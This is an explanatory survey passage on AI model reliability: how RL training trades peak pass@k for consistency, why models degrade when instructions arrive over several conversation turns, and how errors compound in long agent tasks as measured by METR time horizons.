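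Yang also trained one small Qwen model in several ways from the same starting point and tested the results on 3,000 problems. One version trained with reinforcement learning gained 23 points with a single attempt. All four reinforcement-learning versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 attempts they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. A version that instead learned from written solutions gained only 12 points with a single attempt but solved 24 more problems than the base model at 4,096 attempts.

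The loss can be larger if training continues too long. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a Qwen model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. On two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. By then, the model was solving most of its training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, so further training mainly reinforced the solutions it already used most. Stopping after five passes would have kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1 and avoided the drop in pass@256.

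Chen, Zheng and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though more problems became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no observed successes, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. These findings are evidence against treating the base model's pass@k as an upper limit on what training can achieve. Milletarì and Kundu also note that pass@k describes only what a model does now and sets no such limit.

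Yue and colleagues were therefore right that this kind of training can reduce peak performance, but it doesn't always do so, and the loss is usually not large. The benefit to a user who makes one attempt is far larger than the potential loss to a user who makes thousands. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and short programs. For agents, success also depends on how many rounds of tool use they get, so *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes measuring pass@k separately for each limit on the number of rounds.

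### Training for pass@k or pass^k

Developers can train for pass@k directly if ordinary training neglects it. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) divided a model's attempts into groups and rewarded every attempt in a group if any of them succeeded. Failed attempts could therefore be rewarded too, which made trying new approaches less risky. This training raised pass@k without lowering pass@1, and ordinary training afterwards raised pass@1.

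*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains why other experiments with such training have lowered pass@1. For a problem with success rate p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 5, this factor is 3.3 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.0005 for one it solves 90% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on the hard problems. Because all problems share the same model, a change that helps with the hard ones may also help with the easy ones, or it may hurt them, which can lower pass@1.

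Suppose training raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 5% and lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 80%. The average success rate for a single attempt falls from 45.5% to 42.5%, while average pass@10 rises from 55% to 70%. The change helps a user who has a reliable checker and time for ten attempts, but hurts one who needs a good answer on the first attempt.

A compromise is to maximise the average logarithm of the success rate, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes. Each problem's factor is then 1/p, so a problem solved 10% of the time counts nine times as much as one solved 90% of the time, instead of thousands of times as much. This is equivalent to maximising the sum of pass@k over every k, weighted by 1/k, so pass@1 counts most.

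Training for pass^k would have the opposite emphasis. The factor would be kp^(k−1), which with k = 5 is 3.3 for the problem solved 90% of the time and 0.0005 for the one solved 10% of the time. The model would become more reliable on problems it already usually solves and learn very little about hard ones. That might suit a customer-service agent with a fixed set of duties, but the methods described here aim at pass@1 or pass@k, so this effect is calculated rather than observed.

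*Position* (2026) argues for training models to be self-consistent. It proposes adding a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between several outputs, with an adjustable weight. Rewarding agreement alone can reward a model for repeating the same mistake, so the result would depend heavily on how the training balanced agreement against correctness.

### Loss of variety

Training can also make a model's answers less varied. In Yang's controlled comparison, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different final answers per problem. A model trained on written solutions gave 8.6. After reinforcement learning, the model gave about 4, and the most common answer's share of attempts rose from 51% to between 83% and 85%. The model trained with reinforcement learning was much more consistent, whether or not its answers were right. Voting helps such a model less, because its attempts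 already agree most of the time.

Preference training, which teaches a model to write answers that people rate highly, has a similar effect. Kirk and others (2024), cited by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, found that output was less varied after it. A possible reason is that, in the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, training in the ideal case multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. For example, if two slogans are equally likely at first and λ is 0.1, the one with a reward only 0.3 higher ends up with 95% of their combined probability.

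Losing alternative wordings does almost no harm when a model answers a factual question. In brainstorming, though, training toward the average rater's taste removes ideas that a user might have preferred. Less variety also doesn't guarantee steadier quality, since a model can keep returning to one idea and carry it out well only some of the time.

### Which methods give up peaks

Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of trading peak performance for consistency. It usually raises average performance and makes answers more alike, with a small loss in peak performance that appears only after many attempts. That trade suits an agent that handles refunds, but may not suit a research group that runs thousands of attempts at an open problem and can verify them with a proof checker. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, therefore recommends that developers report pass@1 when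 they claim reliability and pass@k when they claim capability.

Deterministic servers also give up peak performance for consistency, since repeating the same prompt can never produce a better answer. Lowering the temperature may lose more than it gains, as it did for DeepSWE.

Some methods improve both consistency and peak performance. Training on written solutions helped Yang's small model at every number of attempts, although the gain with a single attempt was about half as large as with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n with a good checker gives the user a successful result when only some runs succeed, although it doesn't expand what the model can do. Clearer instructions helped all three models in the desktop tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues.

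The choice of scaffold can matter more than any of these. At temperature zero, Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 63.8% of issues with a single attempt. In R2E-Gym, it solved only 60.3% even when one success in five attempts was enough.

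## Why models that take a wrong turn in conversation often stay wrong

Each of a model's replies depends on its earlier ones, so a wrong guess near the start of a conversation can affect every later answer. Laban and colleagues measured how much worse models perform when a user explains a task bit by bit instead of all at once. Their study first appeared in 2025 and won a best paper award at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, according to the study's code page, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

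### Revealing an instruction piece by piece

In one problem that Laban and colleagues used, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the conversation version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then adds, in four separate messages, that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will probably give three hours, and must discard that answer when the user mentions the melting.

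GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn, choosing whichever fit the conversation best and rephrasing it slightly. The tested model was not told that more information was coming. It could answer after every message, and only its best answer counted, so it had more chances to succeed in a conversation than with a single complete instruction.

As a control, the researchers also gave each model all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list in one message. This tested whether splitting the instruction lowered scores by losing information or making the wording harder to follow. With the list, scores were 95.1% of those with the original instruction. They were this close partly because the researchers had already discarded instructions on which models did much worse with the list in preliminary runs. But the list and the conversation contain the same pieces,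 so nearly all of the difference between their scores must come from spreading the pieces over several turns.

The study tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks. The models wrote Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools and table captions, solved school mathematics problems, and summarised sets of documents. Each model attempted about 100 instructions per task, ten times in each setting, which produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

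Scores fell by 39% on average when the instruction came piece by piece. The best runs (the 90th percentile) scored only about 15% lower, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew by 112%. The table shows both percentiles for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Complete instruction, 90th and 10th percentiles | Piece by piece, 90th and 10th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
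| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 and 16 | 59 and 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 and 60 | 66 and 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82 and 68 | 71 and 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 and 70 | 71 and 20 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's good runs in conversation were about as good as its bad runs with a complete instruction. With complete instructions, more capable models were also more consistent, but in conversation all 15 models were about equally inconsistent.

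The percentile measures exaggerate the difference between the best and worst runs because they work poorly for the four pass-or-fail tasks. The 39% fall in the average doesn't have this problem.

Splitting a task across several turns does not always hurt performance. In a translation task where each message added two more sentences to translate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they received the whole document at once. Earlier translations stayed correct as new sentences arrived, whereas in the snowball problem a single new fact changes the whole answer.

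A model can become less consistent as soon as an instruction is split across two messages. On 31 instructions, GPT-4o's gap between percentiles was 19 points with everything in one message and 49 points with the same content in two. Laban and colleagues conclude that further splitting matters little, but in their figures the gap kept growing, to 71 points with eight pieces.

### Four possible causes

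Laban and colleagues suggest four causes, based on patterns in the failed conversations. One is that models answer too early. In the Python and mathematics tasks, conversations where the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns averaged 30.9 points, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison doesn't prove that early answers cause failure, since some problems may be both easy to guess at early and hard to solve.

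Models also tend to build on their earlier wrong answers instead of replacing them. Answers got longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20 to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer, perhaps because they still contained code for requirements the model had invented. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a newer dialogue test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar problem. Its earlier replies still contained old values, and after the user revised a price several times, it reported an outdated one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier.

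A third cause is that models use the middle of a conversation less than its beginning and end. In the summarising task, each message added new documents. Summaries written at the eighth turn took 20% of their citations from that turn and 13% from the first, but only 8% each from the second and third.

The fourth reason is that long replies add assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user said. When the researchers sorted the ten runs of each instruction by the length of the model's replies, the shortest fifth averaged 40.7 points and the longest 35.6. Longer replies went with lower scores in every task except tool calls. Differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap, because the comparison is between runs of the same model on the same instruction, but a conversation that is already going badly may also produce longer replies. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1,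 wrote replies 33% longer than the others, and their scores fell by about as much as the others' did.

### Why temperature zero and reminders helped only partly

Setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero cut the gap between its high- and low-percentile scores from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it had complete instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 points in conversation. Small differences in an early reply can also change what the user says next, so they can grow over several turns.

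Some of the variation came from the simulated user. For GPT-4o-mini, setting only the model's temperature to zero left the gap at about 50 points, while setting only the user's to zero reduced it from 49.8 to 38.5. As in τ-bench, the results therefore reflect some sensitivity to the user's wording as well as inconsistency. Even with both temperatures at zero, each model had a gap of about 30 points.

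Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's requirements, on the four pass-or-fail tasks. The table shows the average scores.

| Setting | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

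The final message in the last row contained the same requirements as the list and told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. The models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than when they received the list with no conversation before it. Since that message contained all the information they needed, something in the earlier conversation was still lowering their scores. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification raised its score by only about one point.

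### How much harm a model's own replies do

In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They replayed finished conversations, keeping the user messages but deleting all the model's earlier replies before it wrote its final answer. Accuracy rose from 16.8% to 54.5% on tool calls and from 60.2% to 78.0% on mathematics. The gains on Python functions and database queries were only about 5 points each.

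The average effect was much smaller in a September 2026 study of five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", which raised scores by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than it did with a complete instruction. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result.

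That percentage somewhat overstates the benefit of editing, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and rerunning a conversation sometimes helps by luck. But when they compared edited and unedited reruns on one of the models, editing helped more than rerunning alone. Most single replacements changed nothing, so the harm seems to come from a few particular replies. Deleting everything the model has written also removes replies that were harmless or useful.

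*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, in eight-turn conversations in which the requirements for a program kept changing. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of the programs lost behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

### Newer models and document retrieval

In February 2026, Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python tasks improved the most, with some models losing only 10 to 20%. Laban expects larger losses with real users, who may change their minds partway through.

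In September 2026, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* extended the test to models that look up documents before answering. It covered 1.5 million simulated conversations about 750 questions that require combining several facts, with ten models and seven retrieval methods. Answer quality fell by 16.3% on average when each search used only the user's latest message, and by 11.7% when it used everything the user had said so far. With the full conversation, the best runs lost only 1.9 points, but the gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points.

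Here, the control with all the pieces in one message showed that some of the loss had nothing to do with conversation. With BM25, a method that matches keywords, scores fell by 11.7 points because the pieces used different wording from the original question. Spreading the pieces over several turns then recovered 5.2 points, since each turn triggered another search. With HippoRAG, which first picks out the names in a question, scores fell by only 1.4 points from the rewording and another 3.4 from the separate turns. Even when both versions of a question had retrieved every necessary passage, the conversation version scored 11.6 points lower.

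The loss also varied between models. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both settings but lost 5.4 points in conversation. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, although its variation between runs nearly doubled.

*ToolTurns* (November 2026), a test of models with tools, found that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell modestly, from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. The test can't isolate the effect of conversation, because the follow-ups were different requests and the automatic judge did not see the tool results from earlier requests. The newest models in these tests are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the results may overstate the problem for the best current models.

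### The explanation from mismatched intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the main problem is a misunderstanding between user and model. They divide the chance of a response R, given the conversation C, into two factors for each thing I that the user might want:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

A model's average score in conversation depends on how likely it is to understand the request and how well it carries out a request it has understood. GPT-5.2 averaged 91% on four tasks when it received complete instructions and 48.5% when the instructions were spread over several turns. (The paper reports the first figure as 92.7%, but the four task scores average 91.1%.) If a misunderstood request never leads to a correct answer, these scores imply that GPT-5.2 understood the user in only about 53% of conversations.

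On this view, an early answer is a reasonable guess at what an average user would want, made by a model whose training rewards being helpful. If the user then adds another detail without objecting, the model may treat that as approval. This is a fair criticism of the simulated user, who seldom said that an answer was wrong before adding the next detail. A real person who read "three hours" might have objected that some snowballs melt.

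Liu and colleagues go further and claim that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify what the user wants. The information is missing in the early turns, but by the last turn the user has stated every requirement, and models do well when they get the same requirements in a list. Liu and colleagues also say that models of all sizes lose about 60% of their performance. In the results they cite, from Laban and colleagues, models lost about 39% on average and kept 61%, with the share kept ranging from 51% to 66%.

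The proposed remedy worked fairly well. A second model, the "mediator", rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the first model then answers. Another model writes general rules for the mediator by comparing a few failed conversations with the complete instructions that succeeded. One rule is to take numbers and details only from the user's messages and ignore the model's replies. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. It worked only from the conversation and these rules, so its success is further evidence that the conversations contained much of the necessary information.

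### Training models to answer as they would in one turn

Chen, Wu and Leskovec showed in *Found in Conversation* (May 2026) that training can close much of the gap, at least in small models. They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on school mathematics problems in two stages. In the first stage, the models learned from examples to ask for missing information and to answer only when they had all of it.

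In the second stage, each model served as its own teacher. One copy received all the pieces in a single message, while another received them over a conversation and wrote its own replies. Both copies had the same information by the final answer. Training then moved the second copy's next-token probabilities closer to those of the first.

The table shows accuracy on the mathematics task. The last column gives the share of the gap between the first two scores that the training closed.

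| Model | List, before training | Conversation, before training | Conversation, after training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 75% |

When given all the pieces in one list, four of the five models scored about the same after training as before or slightly worse, and the smallest lost 7.6 points. So the models did not simply get better at mathematics. They must have learned to use in conversation an ability they already had. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that training cannot solve the problem, but it fits their view that the models have trouble working out the request, not carrying it out.

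The results also help separate the causes that Laban and colleagues proposed. For Llama 3.1 8B, learning to wait raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%, closing about two fifths of the gap. Answering too early therefore probably matters a good deal but isn't the whole problem. The second stage raised accuracy to 71.7% when the model practised on conversations containing its own replies, but only to 60.0% when it practised on prepared ones. The exact contribution of each cause is uncertain because models that had completed only the first stage tended to keep waiting when they should have answered.

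After brief extra training, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and tool calls. But the simulated users were cooperative, the mathematics test had only about 100 problems, and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. Zheng and colleagues tried a related method, which trains a model to reply as if its own earlier replies were absent. Over four tasks, it raised their Qwen model's average score in conversation from 52.8% to 66.1%, still below the 79.3% for complete instructions.

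### Finding the faulty turn

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) proposed a method called Loci for repairing a conversation that has already gone wrong, which training cannot do. Loci finds the misunderstanding and removes only that. Suppose a user looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." Every flight it then suggests will be wrong. When the user rejects one, the assistant can tell that some recorded requirement is mistaken, but not which one.

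Loci considers every option that the user might still want and checks which recorded requirements would have to be wrong if that option were the right one. Options that require fewer mistakes get more weight. The score of a requirement is the total weight of the options that conflict with it:

cᵢ = Σ b(x) × [1 − ℓᵢ(x)]

Here b(x) is the probability that the user wants option x, and ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if x satisfies recorded requirement i and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the assistant has recorded three requirements, a departure time, a price limit and a direct flight, and four flights remain possible. Two conflict only with the departure time, one conflicts only with the price limit, and one conflicts with both the price limit and the direct flight requirement. If each extra mistake makes an option nine times less likely, as it does in the simplest version with 90% trust in each record, the departure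 time has a 64% chance of being wrong, the price limit 36% and the direct flight requirement 4%. Depending on the highest of these probabilities, Loci deletes the requirement most likely to be wrong, asks the user about it or leaves everything as it is.

The researchers tested Loci in games where Llama 3.1 8B asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden object. After a wrong guess, the model needed an average of 8.1 more exchanges to reach the right answer with Loci, and 41.8 when it restarted the game. Asking the model to find its own mistake worked worse than Loci's calculation, perhaps because the same misreadings affected its diagnosis. But Loci requires a complete list of the things a user might want and assumes that the user doesn't change their mind, so it suits booking flights better than writing essays or programs.

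### Starting afresh with a summary

When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. Their experiments support moving to a new conversation. Models did 14 to 18 points better with a list of the requirements in a new conversation than with the same requirements repeated at the end of a failed one. Resetting the context also helps more recent models. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), it gave better results than keeping the full history in 33 of 36 comparisons with GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6, by an average of 15.9 points.

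The summary is the weak part of the advice. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a plain summary of the conversation, its average score rose only from 53.6% to 54.7%, and its score on database queries fell from 52.5% to 44.9%. With the mediator, which rewrote the same conversations according to its rules, the average reached 73.9%. A summary may leave out a requirement or include one that the model invented, so users should compare it with what they asked for. Copying their own messages into a new conversation avoids both errors.

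Restarting also takes more exchanges when the useful information came from the user's answers to the model's questions. In the guessing games, a restart threw away all those answers, which is why it took so many more exchanges than Loci. When Morosini and colleagues tested hotel and travel requests, where a user could restate each requirement in a single reply, a restart took 3.2 exchanges on average and Loci took 2.6.

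## How errors build up over long tasks

A user can tell a chatbot that it has misunderstood a request, but an agent that works alone has to notice its own mistakes. In the simplest model of such work, every step has the same chance of an error, and any error ruins the run. With a 2% chance per step, 36% of runs are error-free after 50 steps (0.98^50) and only 0.004% after 500.

Real agents can sometimes undo a mistake. Suppose an error only takes the agent off course, and an agent that is off course has a 20% chance of returning at each step. Over a long run, departures and returns balance. If e is the error rate and r the recovery rate, e × (share on course) equals r × (share off course), so

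share on course = r / (r + e)

This is 0.20 / 0.22, or about 91%. The next table keeps the error rate at 2% and changes only the recovery rate.

| Chance of returning, per step | On course after 50 steps | On course after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 48% | 33% |
| 5% | 72% | 71% |
| 20% | 91% | 91% |

The long-run share of steps an agent spends on track depends only on the ratio of its error rate to its recovery rate. With an error rate of 2% and a recovery rate of 20%, the share is 91%. Either halving the error rate or doubling the recovery rate raises it to 95%. An agent with an error rate of 5% and a recovery rate of 50% also has a share of 91%, though it would rank far lower than the first agent on a test that counted mistakes.

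The model without recovery underlies a well-known argument that systems which write one token at a time must fail on long outputs. The argument assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of being right and that the system never corrects itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, take these assumptions from a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The table shows that the conclusion fails if the system can sometimes correct itself, because even a 1% recovery rate keeps a third of runs on course indefinitely.

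The argument is still right about errors that nobody can undo, such as a deleted database with no backup. Suppose one error in 20 is irreversible, and the agent has a 20% chance at each step of recovering from the others. About 87% of runs are then on course after 50 steps and 58% after 500. The decline is exponential again, but the share now takes about 760 steps to halve instead of 34. The rate of irreversible errors limits the length of a task, though these may be a small part of all errors.

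When a model cannot recover from its mistakes, a small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the length of task it can complete. Sinha and colleagues show that a model with accuracy p per step has a success rate of s on tasks that are ln(s)/ln(p) steps long. At 99% accuracy, half of runs complete 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9%, half complete 693. That improvement would barely change the score on a benchmark of short questions.

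### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, hired professionals first attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to its success rates against the logarithm of human time and finds where the curve crosses 50% and 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

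METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 80% horizon was a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% horizon. METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon (tdo, *tdko's Shortform*, 2025).

Very different agents can also have the same 50% horizon. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so it partly resembled both Agent A and Agent B.

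Newer models have much longer horizons, but the figures are far less precise. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that the times humans need for them are often guesses. METR (2026) had just enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

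METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Drawing on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, but no model met the standard on work that calls for judgement.

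The growth rate of AI models' time horizons is better established than the length of those horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

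The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for them as 30-minute ones. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

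Work inside companies may be even harder than the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own research. This estimate is one commentator's, and it compares two quite different kinds of data.

### Whether agents have a half-life

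In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the way success rates fall as tasks get longer. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days.

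Under the proposal, knowing one horizon is enough to calculate all the others. The horizon for a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, adding a nine at a given task length would take about two more years. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported for recent models, it would take one year.

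Ord drew exponential curves beside METR's for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall, though better for some agents than others. The exponential curves also have one adjustable number instead of two. But the measured 80% horizons are less than a third as long as the 50% horizons. The table compares two curves for GPT-5. One assumes a constant failure rate and passes through the measured 50% horizon, and the other is a logistic curve through both measured horizons.

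| Prediction for GPT-5 | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 25 minutes (measured) |
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | about 30 seconds |
| Success on tasks of about 9 hours | 6% | 24% |

The curves differ most at the extremes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could distort the result. Anyone who needs that level of reliability would have to test for it directly.

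A constant failure rate fitted people's results less well than the agents'. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another possibility is that the data mixed people of different ability.

Ord has since abandoned the assumption that the failure rate is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes how Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve. Its shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if the rate falls during the task. The estimates were about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. Ord then concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", as if an agent became less likely to fail at any given moment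 the further it got.

Zhao shows that horizon curves cannot support that conclusion either. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. The average success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks, 41% on two-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks. If every task had a 50% chance of failure per hour, the success rates would be 50%, 25% and 6%. The hourly failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

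Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate within a task is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed at it four times in a row as to succeed once at an equally difficult task four times as long. The horizon for four successes out of four should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which that horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this implies a shape parameter of about 1.6, so agents would become more likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's second conclusion. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also reports a rising failure rate and advises companies to plan for shorter tasks than a constant rate would allow.

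This reading holds only if the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of small calculations, each using the result of the one before. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the same chain continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered the success rate on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt appeared to be the largest cause.

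Long tasks can therefore be harder from the start, before any errors build up. The models also did worse on the later steps of these chains. If Qwen3-8B had done as well on the second half as on the first, the share of its runs with all 48 steps right would have been about 50 percentage points higher. For gpt-oss-20b, the difference was 13 points. The tasks were artificial and the models small, but these tests measure progress within a run, which METR's curves do not. A half-life is still a convenient approximation near the 50% horizon, but it is poor evidence about whether agents recover from mistakes.

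### Errors that make further errors likelier

Sinha and colleagues studied why models do worse on later steps of a task. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

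The models were Qwen3 and Gemma3 in several sizes, and they answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had given a wrong total in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models completed more turns before making an error, although the small ones could already do each step.

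The model's accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An old error therefore didn't count again, so the decline came from new errors.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than on the first turn, so the length of the text explained some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. It occurs because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, which after many mistakes is to make another.

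Increasing model size solved only the problem of length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still did worse as errors in the history increased. The study's appendix reports the same effect in more realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA.

Reasoning removed the effect in this test. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model to get the task right rather than just continue the text. Another is that the models began each turn without their reasoning from previous turns, and their new reasoning did not refer to their old answers.

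Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. The researchers measured how many additions each model could complete with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six without reasoning, while GPT-5 with reasoning reached 2,176. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. These models are from 2025, and a few lines of code would do the same sums without error, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how they will perform in practice.

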